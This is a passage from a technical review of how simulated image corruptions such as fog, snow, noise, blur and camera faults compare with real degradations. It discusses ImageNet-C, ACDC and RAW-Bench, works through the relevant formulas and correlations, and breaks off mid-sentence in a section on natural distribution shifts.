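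A benchmark like ImageNet-C can't reveal this problem because it compresses every category equally. In a real collection, compression can vary with content, for example if one website supplies most of the pictures of a product and another supplies the rest of the collection. Ramos and colleagues call their arrangement extreme and don't measure how often similar ones occur.

One study looked for traces of cameras in 356,459 real photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, which came with records of the camera and its settings. It covered the central 95% of each picture to hide the subject, then trained a linear classifier to identify the manufacturer from what was left. Classifiers using encoders of CLIP's type all exceeded 20% accuracy, and some passed 30%, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine manufacturers. The training and test pictures came from different photographers, so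 the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising one person's style.

A second real dataset, PairCams, contains 730 pairs of photographs of the same object or scene, one from a smartphone and one from an older digital camera. Given one photograph as a query, an encoder had to find its match among several candidates. Some encoders were almost always right when the incorrect candidates came from a different type of camera than the query, but the success rate of one of these encoders fell below 85% when they came from the same type. A phone and an older camera differ in lens, sensor, processing and compression, so the experiment can't separate the effect of JPEG from the rest. It does show that ordinary differences between cameras can change which pictures a network treats as similar, even when the photographs have no obvious damage.

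Training can reduce this sensitivity. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-type encoder with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. These augmentations made the compression setting much harder to identify and greatly reduced its influence on recognition. They also weakened traces of the camera, but less consistently.

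## Do simulated fog, snow and darkness rank models as real weather and night do?

The effect of fog grows with distance, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record, so software that adds fog must estimate distances or ignore them. ImageNet-C ignores them, so its weather looks crude. A direct test of whether it still ranks models as real conditions do found strong agreement for snow and weak agreement for fog and night, although ImageNet-C has no corruption that resembles night.

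### How fog fades a scene

Fog consists of tiny water droplets that scatter light. Suppose each metre of fog removes a small fraction $b$ of the light coming from an object. If we cut the distance $d$ into $n$ short steps, the share of light that gets through is

$$\left(1-\frac{bd}{n}\right)^n,$$

which approaches $e^{-bd}$ as the steps get shorter. This share is the transmission, $t$. The droplets also scatter daylight towards the camera, which replaces the light that the object has lost. The standard model of fog therefore mixes two kinds of light at every pixel:

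$$I = Jt + A(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-bd}.$$

Here $J$ is the object's light in clear air, $A$ is the light of fog so thick that nothing shows through it, and $I$ is what the camera receives.

When $b$ is 0.03 per metre, the camera receives 74% of the light from a dog 10 m away and 5% of the light from trees 100 m away. The rest of what the camera sees in each place is fog. Differences between neighbouring points shrink by the same factor, so the dog keeps 74% of its contrast and the trees keep 5%. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) defines visibility as the greatest distance at which $t$ is at least 0.05. That distance is $2.996/b$, or 100 m here. Fog by definition reduces visibility to less than 1 km, so $b$ must be at least 0.003.

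The model assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that $A$ is the same across the picture. The second assumption generally holds only by day, because at night every lamp lights up the fog around it.

The model also describes light, not sRGB values. Suppose a dark coat gives off 5% as much light as white, the fog gives off 80%, and $t$ is 0.5. The camera then receives 42.5% as much light as it would from white and, with a simple power curve, stores it as 0.68. Software that mixes the sRGB values of the coat and fog gets 0.58, which corresponds to only 30% as much light as white. The simulated fog is therefore too thin over dark objects. Correcting this requires the camera's tone curve, and Sakaridis and colleagues point out that nobody recorded it for the street pictures they used.

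Simulated fog also has the wrong noise level. The formula multiplies the noise in the clear photograph by $t$, along with the detail. A real sensor adds its noise after the fog has faded the trees, so the noise is at full strength while the trees keep only 5% of their contrast.

### Fog, frost and snow in ImageNet-C

In yamle's copy of the code, the fog corruption computes

$$y=(x+cF)\,\frac{m}{m+c},$$

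where $x$ is the clean value, $m$ the highest value in the picture, $c$ a constant that sets the strength, and $F$ a random cloud pattern between 0 and 1. Most photographs contain some white, so $m$ is usually close to 1, and the formula becomes

$$y = x\,\frac{1}{1+c}+F\,\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

This is the scattering model with a transmission of $1/(1+c)$ and the cloud pattern in place of $A$. The constant $c$ runs from 1.5 at severity level 1 to 3 at level 5, so the transmission runs from 0.40 to 0.25. The transmission is the same at every pixel, so the dog and the trees behind it lose the same share of their contrast, as if they were equally far from the camera. In real fog with $b = 0.03$, that distance would be 31 m at level 1 and 46 m at level 5.

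The cloud pattern comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which repeatedly fills the gaps in a coarse grid with the average of the surrounding points plus a random offset. The offsets shrink at each finer step, but more slowly at higher severity levels, which makes the clouds rougher. Levels 3 and 4 differ only in how quickly the offsets shrink. Where the pattern is close to 0, the software darkens the picture without adding fog, so white fur drops to a brightness of 0.4 at level 1. Daytime fog doesn't leave such dark patches, because it replaces the light it removes.

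The frost corruption overlays a random piece of a photograph of frost. At severity level 3, it adds 0.7 times the frost picture to 0.7 times the original. The ice crystals are real, but they don't affect the image as frost on a windscreen would. Windscreen frost is close to the lens and usually out of focus, and it scatters the light from the scene behind it. The overlay is sharp and does not blur the scene.

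For snow, the software generates random noise, enlarges it, keeps only the brightest specks and smears them into streaks. It then whitens the whole picture and adds the streaks twice, the second time upside down. At severity level 3, the whitening raises black from 0 to 0.15 and mid-grey from 0.5 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is white. The streaks imitate flakes falling during an exposure reasonably well, but the software doesn't add snow cover. Real snow also settles on roads, roofs and parked cars, where it hides edges and markings.

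### Synthetic fog that follows distance

Driving researchers have long used the scattering model with real distances. Sakaridis and colleagues started from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. People have labelled every pixel in 5,000 of the pictures as road, car, person and so on. Labelling pixels this way is called semantic segmentation, and networks that do it are usually scored by mean intersection over union. This is the area where the network's label and the human label for a category overlap, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over all categories. The maximum is 100.

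The Cityscapes cameras recorded two views of each scene, from which software can calculate distance, but the resulting depth maps have large holes and errors. Sakaridis and colleagues divided each picture into about 2,000 patches of similar colour and fitted a flat surface to every patch with enough reliable depth values. They gave each remaining patch the surface of a nearby patch that looked similar. Finally, they smoothed the transmission without blurring it across object edges.

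Sunny scenes still looked wrong, because they kept hard shadows and strong contrast under the fog. For their high-quality set, the researchers therefore used only pictures with an overcast sky, and only where the software had taken the fog's colour from the sky. This left 550 of 3,475 pictures. They made each in five densities, with visibility from 600 m down to 50 m. The result is Foggy Cityscapes. (Names for densities vary: *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) calls $b=0.03$ "light fog", although it is the second-thickest of the five densities in Foggy Cityscapes.)

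To test whether training on this fog helps in real fog, they collected 101 photographs of real fog, half taken with a phone around Zurich and half from the web. They took networks trained on clear Cityscapes pictures and trained them further on synthetic fog with a visibility of 300 m.

| Network and further training | Score on 101 real foggy photographs |
|---|---|
| Dilation10, none | 34.9 |
| Dilation10, 498 foggy pictures with crudely filled depth | 36.2 |
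| Dilation10, 498 foggy pictures with the full method | 37.8 |
| RefineNet, none | 44.3 |
| RefineNet, 498 foggy pictures | 46.3 |
| RefineNet, the same plus 20,000 foggy pictures with automatic labels | 49.7 |

The automatic labels came from a network that had seen the clear version of each picture. Better depth data gave better results, which suggests that distance matters. Fog density mattered too. Training Dilation10 on thicker fog, with a visibility of 150 m, gave a score of only 36.1. Sakaridis and colleagues concluded that light or medium fog dominated their test photographs. In a smaller test of object detection on 33 photographs, training on light synthetic fog raised average precision for cars from 30.5 to 35.3 but left it at 10.3 for people.

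These gains are modest, and the test was small. The gains were also measured only against the original networks. Without a comparison to a network given the same extra training on the clear versions of the pictures, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the fog.

### A larger test on real weather

Four years later, *ACDC* (Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences; Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) presented 4,006 labelled photographs taken on Swiss roads, about 1,000 each in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. The researchers filmed from a car with a GoPro over several days and kept only the stretches where the fog, rain or snow was intense. They also drove each route by day in clear weather, so every photograph taken in adverse conditions has a clear counterpart from nearly the same spot. Annotators could consult the clear picture and the original video when fog or darkness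 hid an object. Labelling took 3.3 hours per photograph on average.

ACDC doesn't confirm the earlier benefit of Foggy Cityscapes:

| Training | Fog | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Cityscapes pictures (RefineNet) | 46.4 | 29.0 | 43.3 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 45.6 | 29.5 | 41.4 |
| A later version of the synthetic fog, plus real fog without labels | 51.2 | 32.0 | 47.6 |
| Adaptation to pictures taken at night | 50.7 | 32.7 | 48.9 |

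The network trained on Foggy Cityscapes scored slightly lower in real fog than RefineNet trained only on clear weather, possibly because the researchers chose intense fog for ACDC, whereas their earlier training fog was fairly light. Adding real fog to the training clearly improved the score. But a network adapted to night pictures did nearly as well in fog as the one trained on fog, so these gains need not come from learning about fog in particular.

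Later simulations are more elaborate. In *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) rendered 25,000 street scenes, including the fog, entirely by computer. Models trained on these scenes did better on real fog than earlier methods, and combining the scenes with the earlier data improved results further. According to *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026), the later SynFog dataset simulates the whole path from foggy scene to finished picture, and its makers report better transfer to real fog than with simpler methods.

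In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) criticise Foggy Cityscapes for giving fog an unnatural colour cast. They based the colour in their own simulation on more than 2,000 real foggy photographs and used a network to estimate distance. People preferred their images to those of an established method in 93% of 440 side-by-side comparisons.

The benefit for detection was much smaller. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on synthetic fog and then on real fog. With the usual settings for the second stage, these detectors did worse than detectors trained only on real fog, because the second stage didn't undo some of what they had learned from the simulation. Making the training steps ten times larger fixed this, and the synthetic fog then added up to 0.0117 to average precision on a scale from 0 to 1. Synthetic fog that looks convincing to people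 may therefore still improve training only slightly.

### Ranking networks on simulated and real weather

To compare existing models, simulated corruptions only need to rank them in the same order as real conditions do. Agnihotri and colleagues tested this by running segmentation networks on ImageNet-C's corruptions and on ACDC. All the networks had been trained on clear Cityscapes pictures. The paper lists 26 of them for Cityscapes, from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023). For the simulated test, the researchers applied all 15 corruptions to the Cityscapes validation pictures at severity level 3 only, because an earlier study had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong for this kind of task.

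They then compared each network's scores on the two tests. The first three columns below give their comparisons and Pearson correlations. The last two give a 95% confidence interval and the expected share of network pairs that rank in the same order on both tests, where guessing would give 50%. Both follow from the correlations if we treat the 26 networks as independent draws from a joint normal distribution.

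| Simulated | Real (ACDC) | Correlation | 95% interval | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All four conditions | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59% |

Agnihotri and colleagues also took each network's worst score among the 15 corruptions, which correlated slightly better with scores on ACDC than the mean did. Two other ways of scoring segmentation gave similar results, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.86.

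They conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones when comparing models. Collecting and labelling real photographs in bad weather is expensive, and average scores on synthetic corruptions already rank models in much the same order. They acknowledge that fog and brightness are exceptions and call for better simulations of both. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, states the conclusion more strongly, saying that researchers don't need to photograph bad conditions.

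Among single corruptions, greater realism doesn't mean a better correlation with real conditions. Simulated snow has the best correlation, although it leaves out snow on the ground, which confuses models in real scenes. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate network on each condition in ACDC, the one trained on snow scored lowest on road and pavement, probably because snow made the two look alike. Simulated frost predicted results in real fog better than simulated fog did. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost's pale, semi-transparent overlay changes a picture in a similar way to fog. That is plausible, but the intervals overlap widely, and with so few networks the difference could be chance.

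### Night, place and camera

The result for night is weak because the brightness corruption only lightens pictures. At severity level 3, a dark grey road with a brightness of 0.2 becomes mid-grey at 0.5, and anything above 0.7 reaches the maximum of 1.

Agnihotri and colleagues write that brightness corruptions struggle to model night, but the benchmark doesn't simulate night, since its brightness corruptions overexpose images. The correlation of 0.270 therefore shows that overexposure is a poor substitute for darkness, not whether a proper simulation of darkness would rank networks correctly. The depth-based corruptions by Kar and colleagues include one for low light. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* applied it to object detectors, but without real photographs for comparison. Agnihotri and colleagues name the depth-based set as a next step.

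The two tests differ in cameras and roads as well as weather. The simulated test uses Cityscapes pictures from the same cameras as the training pictures. The ACDC pictures were taken with a different camera on Swiss roads, including motorways and country roads. In fog, rain and snow, that camera was behind the windscreen, so the glass also affected the pictures. A network's low score on ACDC may come from any of these differences.

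Sakaridis and colleagues trained the network DeepLabv3+ on 400 ACDC photographs from one condition at a time and tested it on all four conditions.

| Training pictures | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC, fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC, night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| ACDC, rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC, snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

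Training on fog raised the score in fog by 23.0 points. Training on rain, without any foggy pictures, raised it by 19.5 points, 85% as much. Rain and fog share grey skies and low contrast, so some of this may be due to the weather. But training on night pictures achieved 56% of the gain, and a Swiss road at night looks very different from one in daytime fog. The night and fog pictures share a region, camera and labelling method. Much of the score that networks lose on ACDC's fog therefore seems to come from the change of surroundings and camera.

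This could affect the correlations in either direction. If networks differ in how well they handle Swiss roads, and this is unrelated to how well they handle the simulated corruptions, the added scatter lowers the correlation. If some networks handle any unfamiliar image better, both of their scores improve and the correlation rises, even if the corruptions simulate real weather poorly.

Researchers could separate the two effects using the clear photographs that ACDC pairs with its foggy ones. They could label some of the clear photographs, test each network on the clear and foggy photographs of the same place, and compare the drop in score with the drop caused by adding simulated fog to the clear photograph. The camera would be the same in both, although its position relative to the windscreen would still differ. The strength of the fog would remain a problem because real weather "cannot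 be dialled in" (*FogDrive*, 2026).

### Clean accuracy as a confounder

The correlations may also partly reflect general quality, since better networks tend to score higher on every test. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports that networks that score higher on clean pictures also tend to score higher on corrupted ones.

The partial correlation measures what is left once we account for this. In effect, we predict both scores from clean accuracy and correlate the parts that the predictions miss. If $r_{sr}$ is the correlation between simulated and real scores, and $r_{cs}$ and $r_{cr}$ are the correlations of clean accuracy with each, the partial correlation is

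$$\frac{r_{sr}-r_{cs}\,r_{cr}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{cs}^2)(1-r_{cr}^2)}}.$$

Agnihotri and colleagues don't give $r_{cs}$ or $r_{cr}$. If we suppose that both are 0.8, their overall correlation of 0.76 shrinks to

$$\frac{0.76-0.64}{0.36}\approx 0.33.$$

The 0.8 is an invented number, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed correlation of clean accuracy with each score | What remains of 0.759 |
|---|---|
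| 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.87 | 0.01 |

So the published figure is consistent with the simulation adding a lot of information beyond clean accuracy or adding none. The snow result is more robust, since 0.867 would fall only to 0.63 under the same assumption of 0.8.

Agnihotri and colleagues could reply that their weak results count against clean accuracy being such a strong confounder. If clean accuracy had a correlation of 0.8 with both simulated and real scores in every comparison, the correlation between those scores could never fall below 0.28, but for brightness and night it is 0.270. Moderate lightening changes a picture little, so scores under it are probably close to clean scores. If so, the low correlation means that clean accuracy is a poor guide to performance at night.

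Results on ACDC give some support for this. Sakaridis and colleagues report that HRNet scores 80.4 on clear Cityscapes pictures, while DeepLabv2, an older network, scores 65.1. On ACDC, DeepLabv2 leads by 38.0 to 35.3. After training on ACDC, HRNet leads again, by 75.0 to 55.3. They suspect that HRNet had adapted too closely to Cityscapes. This is only one pair of networks, but it shows that a 15-point lead on clear pictures can disappear in bad conditions.

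If general quality is what helps in snow, a simulated test that measures general quality still leads to the right choice of network, whatever the reason the simulated and real tests agree. But clean accuracy would then lead to the same choice without any simulation. The simulated score is useful to the extent that it predicts real performance better than clean accuracy does. The group has the data to check this, because it ran the same networks on clean pictures, corrupted pictures and pictures taken in real adverse conditions.

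Network type is a second possible confounder. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* finds that networks with transformer backbones, which relate distant parts of a picture to each other, withstand corruption much better than convolutional ones, which build up their analysis from small neighbourhoods of pixels. If transformers also do better on ACDC, the gap between the two types could produce a high correlation even if the order within each type were random. The simulation would then identify the better type but would not help someone choose between transformers.

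The same benchmark compared networks trained on Cityscapes with networks of the same designs trained on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes with 150 categories. Scores on clean images agreed closely between the two datasets, but worst-case scores under corruption correlated only weakly. Resistance to corruption therefore depends on the training images as well as the design. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the ACDC results to ImageNet classifiers, which differ from these networks in task, training images and categories.

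### Ranking models and predicting losses

Even a perfect correlation does not measure how much accuracy a model will lose. Suppose three networks score 70, 60 and 50 in simulated fog and 40, 35 and 30 in real fog. The correlation is exactly 1, but the simulated scores overestimate real performance by 20 to 30 points. Agnihotri and colleagues rightly limit their claim to relative comparisons.

Real weather and darkness can greatly lower a model's score. HRNet scores 80.4 on clear Cityscapes images, but on ACDC it scores 44.8 in rain, 38.4 in fog, 35.1 in snow and 20.6 at night. A carmaker deciding whether a system is safe in fog needs figures like these, which a ranking doesn't provide.

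One could fit a line through the networks' simulated and real scores and use it to predict a new network's real score from its simulated one. With a correlation of 0.759, the typical error would be 65% of the spread among the networks' real scores, compared with 100% for guessing the average. The error would be 50% for snow and 94% for fog. The line would hold only for similar networks, the same severity level and the mix of places, cameras and weather in ACDC. Fitting it also requires labelled photographs of real bad weather, which the simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

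## Are benchmark severities and single corruptions realistic?

ImageNet-C rates the strength of every corruption from 1 to 5, but these levels have no common unit. Level 3 refers to a disk size for defocus blur and a quality setting for JPEG, so to compare the two, researchers have to measure how far each corrupted image is from its original. The benchmark also applies one corruption at a time, whereas a bad photograph usually has several defects.

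### What a severity level amounts to

Becker and colleagues used three measures. The first is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), familiar from the denoising and deblurring tests. For a typical error of $e$ brightness levels out of 255, it is

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{e}.$$

A lower PSNR means a stronger corruption. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows of the two pictures, and equals 1 for identical pictures. LPIPS measures how much a trained network's internal responses to the two pictures differ, and equals 0 for identical pictures.

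They ran the corruption software on photographs from COCO, a standard collection for object detection, and averaged the results. Besides ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions and its four extra ones, they measured 24 distortions from research on how people judge picture quality and 16 simulated camera failures. A selection:

| Degradation | PSNR at level 1 (dB) | Level 3 | Level 5 | LPIPS at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
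| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 15.8 | 10.6 | 0.51 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6 | 22.2 | 20.7 | 0.43 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 0.31 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 0.39 |
| JPEG | 28.1 | 26.7 | 24.4 | 0.29 |
| Elastic transformation | 14.4 | 18.7 | 18.2 | 0.21 |
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C version | 27.5 | 22.9 | 20.8 | 0.40 |
| Gaussian blur, picture-quality version | 50.0 | 27.4 | 21.3 | 0.16 |
| Camera failure: white balance | 29.9 | 28.9 | 27.3 | 0.08 |
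| Camera failure: data cable | 32.9 | 18.1 | 12.9 | 0.35 |

At severity level 3, the typical error is 12 brightness levels for JPEG and 83 for frost. JPEG at its strongest changes pixel values less (15 brightness levels) than Gaussian noise at its weakest (20). Level 1 Gaussian blur in ImageNet-C is about as strong as level 3 in the picture-quality version, where level 1 leaves the picture unchanged.

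Some severity scales don't rise steadily. Elastic transformation is strongest at level 2, with 12.8 dB, then weakens sharply, and by all three measures level 5 is milder than level 1. Becker and colleagues explain that some lower levels shift the whole picture farther than higher ones do. A shift of a few pixels hardly matters to a classifier, but it puts nearly every pixel in the wrong place, so the measures probably exaggerate how harmful levels 1 and 2 are.

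PSNR and LPIPS also rank the strength of corruptions differently. Fog at level 3 changes pixel values more than Gaussian noise does, but its LPIPS is much lower, probably because fog leaves outlines and textures recognisable. Neither metric is a reliable guide to how hard an image is to classify. At level 3, the brightness corruption has a typical pixel error of 58 levels and frosted glass only 23, yet ResNet-50 had its lowest corruption error under brightness and its highest under frosted glass. For this reason, Becker and colleagues call their measurements descriptive, not predictive.

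The SSIM figures need particular caution. The two versions of Gaussian blur at level 5 have similar PSNR and LPIPS, but their distance from perfect SSIM is 0.032 in one table and 0.393 in the other, which suggests that the figures were calculated with different SSIM settings. The measurements also come from COCO images, which are larger than the 224-pixel images in ImageNet-C, so the same software may not degrade both equally.

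### What the levels do to detectors

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to COCO and two other datasets and found that standard detectors lost a great deal of performance. Becker and colleagues added the other two families in their later benchmark, COCO-Degradation. They applied every degradation at all five levels to 5,000 pictures and tested the detector YOLOv10-m, then checked that three other detectors showed the same trends.

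At the same nominal level, ImageNet-C's corruptions generally hurt detection more than the picture-quality distortions did. Becker and colleagues say this is because Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C as a stress test, whereas the picture-quality researchers spaced their levels so that people would notice each step, which often leaves the objects intact. The camera failures caused the abrupt collapses mentioned earlier.

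Part of the contrast between the first two families may come from faulty software. Five of the 24 picture-quality distortions, including impulse noise and quantisation, left the pictures unchanged at every level. JPEG in that family reached 0.5 dB at level 5. That is a typical error of 241 out of 255, roughly what swapping black and white would produce, and no ordinary JPEG encoder does this. If the detectors received these same pictures, the family's average is weak evidence about the effects of picture-quality distortions as their designers intended them.

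Elastic transformation also moves the objects in an image without moving the boxes that mark their correct positions, so a detector can lose points for locating an object correctly.

### How strong are real degradations?

Becker and colleagues' method needs a clean version of every picture, which real photographs rarely have. Datasets that pair damaged pictures with clean ones, such as SIDD for phone noise and RSBlur for camera shake, are the exceptions. Restoration scores on these pairs give a rough idea of how severe the damage is. A restored picture should be closer to the clean reference than the damaged one was, so its PSNR is normally an upper limit on the damaged picture's PSNR.

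| Real pairs | PSNR after restoration | Mildest similar ImageNet-C corruption |
|---|---|---|
| SIDD, noise (white-noise denoisers) | 27 to 29 dB | Gaussian noise, 22.3 dB |
| RSBlur, camera shake (crudest training pictures) | 30.1 dB | motion blur, 23.8 dB |
| RealDOF, defocus (real training photographs) | 25.0 dB | defocus blur, 24.6 dB |

The untreated defocused photographs in RealDOF are probably about as far from their references as ImageNet-C's level 1 images are from theirs, or farther. Some of that distance comes from scene changes between the two shots rather than from blur. For SIDD and RSBlur, the limits are too loose to match the photographs to a severity level.

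These scores describe pictures at full size. In the earlier example of blotchy noise, shrinking the photograph for a classifier divided the noise by about four. For such a photograph to have a typical error of 20 levels after shrinking, which matches ImageNet-C's mildest Gaussian noise, it would need an error of about 78 levels at full size. That is close to the benchmark's severity 5, so even severity 1 represents very heavy noise for large photographs. Small crops from a photograph don't get this noise reduction.

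Paired datasets also don't show how often each strength occurs. Rim and colleagues chose a long exposure for RSBlur to get blur, and DND uses a high ISO setting to get noise. People delete many of their blurred pictures, and phones are designed to avoid taking them. To learn what classifiers receive in practice, researchers would have to sample ordinary photographs and estimate their quality without a reference, which Becker and colleagues suggest as an extension. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network* (2025) has the related aim of estimating the distribution of quality in large image collections and relating it to network performance.

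The frequencies can decide which model is better. Take two invented classifiers under noise:

| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Equal weights | 80% at level 1, 5% at each other level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A, accuracy (%) | 78 | 70 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 56.6 | 72.7 |
| Classifier B, accuracy (%) | 74 | 70 | 64 | 54 | 42 | 60.8 | 70.7 |

Model B would score higher on ImageNet-C because the benchmark weights the five severity levels equally. For someone whose pictures are mostly just slightly noisy, model A would be the better choice, even if the simulated noise matched real noise perfectly.

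### Why degradations come together

In the photograph of a dog running at dusk, most of the damage comes from the low light. It makes the phone lengthen the exposure, amplify the signal and smooth more strongly, before sharpening and compressing the result. Blur, noise and loss of texture therefore tend to get worse together. ImageNet-C instead adds noise to photographs that may be sharp and bright, and blur to photographs with little noise.

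Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* that real imaging conditions often result from several interacting factors in the environment, sensor and processing, so tests of isolated distortions don't transfer easily to them. Drenkow and Unberath (2023) had earlier built RobustCLEVR, a benchmark in which researchers specify how one imaging condition depends on another before the software generates the pictures. Researchers can use it to simulate a dark scene in which noise and blur increase together, but they have to supply the right dependencies.

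The order of the steps can also matter. Two plain convolutions, such as a blur and a simple sharpening filter, give the same result in either order, but order matters when a step adds something new, such as noise, or treats weak and strong signals differently. For example, blurring an already noisy picture leaves too little noise, as we saw with low light.

Compression rounds, so it affects weak and strong signals differently. Suppose faint stripes in the fur have a JPEG coefficient of 7 and the step size is 16. The encoder rounds 7/16 to 0, the stripes vanish, and later sharpening can't bring them back. If the ISP sharpens first and raises the coefficient to 10.5, the encoder rounds 10.5/16 to 1, and the decoder returns 16. The stripes survive at more than twice their original strength. A blotch of leftover noise with the same coefficient would also survive, and a classifier might mistake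 it for texture.

Becker and colleagues' software can apply chains of degradations in a fixed order or at random, and they ask users to report the order. Their main results come from single degradations, which keeps the effect of each severity level separate.

### Corruptions inserted before the ISP

RAW-Bench, a benchmark introduced in *RAW-Adapter*, simulates degradation closer to the sensor by applying its 17 corruptions to RAW images. These include lens flare, vignetting, a damaged sensor and the colour response of other cameras. Fog varies with estimated distance, and both fog and blur are applied to values proportional to light, which avoids two of the main faults of ImageNet-C's versions. The corruptions are applied to 4,259 Nikon photographs for detecting three types of object and 1,153 iPhone photographs for segmentation.

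The table gives the scores of two networks that worked directly on RAW images and had trained only on normal ones.

| Test pictures | Detection (average precision) | Segmentation (intersection over union) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.7 | 57.6 |
| Sensor noise | 82.9 | 32.4 |
| Defocus blur | 38.0 | 37.8 |
| Low light | 74.9 | 29.7 |
| Flare | 44.4 | 22.0 |
| Low light and flare | 17.5 | 6.1 |
| Fog | 54.7 | 29.7 |
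| Rain | 58.0 | 4.1 |
| Rain and fog | 52.8 | 7.8 |

The same corruption can affect one task much more than another. Sensor noise reduced the detector's score by about 5% and the segmentation network's by 44%, although the tasks also used different networks and cameras. The segmentation scores for fog and low light are identical to two decimals, which may be a copying error.

Low light and flare together are much worse than their separate effects suggest. If each removed the same share of the detection score as it did alone, the combination would score 37.9, not 17.5. The formula explains why. RAW-Bench computes

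$$y = lx+F+n,$$

where $x$ is the original RAW image, $l$ a random fraction of the light between 0.05 and 0.4, $F$ the flare and $n$ the noise. The scene gets darker but the flare doesn't, so relative to the scene it becomes 2.5 to 20 times as strong. A street lamp at night has a similar effect.

Rain and fog go the other way. Multiplying their separate effects predicts a detection score of 36.2, but the detector scored 52.8, only slightly less than in fog alone. In segmentation, adding fog to rain even raised the score, and it did so for three other systems as well. Here the formula is

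$$y=(x+R)\,t+A\,(1-t),$$

where $R$ is the rain, $A$ the light of the fog and $t$ the share of light that gets through from the background. The simulation adds the rain before the fog, so the fog fades the streaks as much as the distant scene behind them. A drop falling a metre from the lens has almost no fog in front of it, and its streak should stay visible. Adding the nearby rain after the fog would correct this and might well reverse the result.

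Detectors lose much of their accuracy in RAW-Bench because the corruptions are unfamiliar, rather than because they destroy information. Training a detector on pictures with both low light and flare raised its score on such pictures from 17.5 to 64.3. Training on normal RAW images with random changes to brightness, colour, noise and blur also helped. It raised scores in simulated low light by 2.4 to 9.0 points for three systems that train the RAW processing and the detector together.

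The same augmentation added only 0.1 to 0.7 points on LOD's real low-light photographs, with the same type of detector. The detectors in that test had trained on LOD's own dark images and had less left to learn, so the result doesn't show that the simulated gains were illusory. But this is the paper's only test of the augmentation on real degradations.

### Simulated camera failures

RAW-Bench leaves out errors by the ISP, such as wrong white balance. COCO-Degradation includes them among its 16 camera failures, which come from a 2024 benchmark. Five of these failures occur at the camera (fog, an obstructed lens, a broken focus motor and two kinds of damaged sensor), eight in the ISP and three in the electronics that synchronise, store and transfer the picture. In the benchmark's tests of 12 detectors on COCO and driving scenes, faults that changed colours were especially harmful, and a detector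 with a high score on clean pictures could still be vulnerable. Existing methods for making detectors more robust helped only to a limited extent.

The finding about colour may partly reflect how strong the simulated faults are. In Becker and colleagues' measurements, a faulty colour conversion runs from 19.7 dB at level 1 to 8.9 dB at level 5, while faulty white balance stays between 29.9 and 27.3 dB. The tone-curve fault has 14.5 dB at level 1, 29.8 at level 2 and 16.6 at level 3, as if level 2 were almost the correct setting. An average over five such levels mixes severe faults with nearly harmless ones. (Becker and colleagues wrote their own versions of the failures from the published descriptions, so the original strengths may differ.)

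Detectors don't need everything an ISP does for human viewers. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) simulated an earlier set of failures, and several detectors kept an average precision of at least 70% on pictures without normal sharpening. Two forms of banding did little harm, but some detectors couldn't process pictures that hadn't been demosaiced. No detector was significantly more robust than the others, whereas in the 2024 benchmark transformer-based detectors were less likely to miss objects.

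Both sets of failures are simulated, which is harder to do accurately with COCO because it contains only finished pictures. Software that imitates a failing ISP has to start from the output of a working one, which has already filled in dead pixels, balanced the colours and clipped the highlights.

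## Do models that resist simulated corruptions do better on photographs degraded in ordinary use?

Everyday photographs contain real degradations, so researchers don't have to guess how a lens or an ISP fails. But these photographs rarely come with a clean picture of the same scene, so it is hard to tell how much the degradation reduced accuracy. In 2020, two groups of researchers tested classifiers on unmodified photographs and disagreed about whether success on synthetic corruptions carries over to them.

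### The dispute of 2020

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. They wanted to separate robustness from clean accuracy. Suppose classifier A scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% on a new set of photographs, while classifier B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the new set, but it lost 14 points and A lost only 5. Their measure, effective robustness, is

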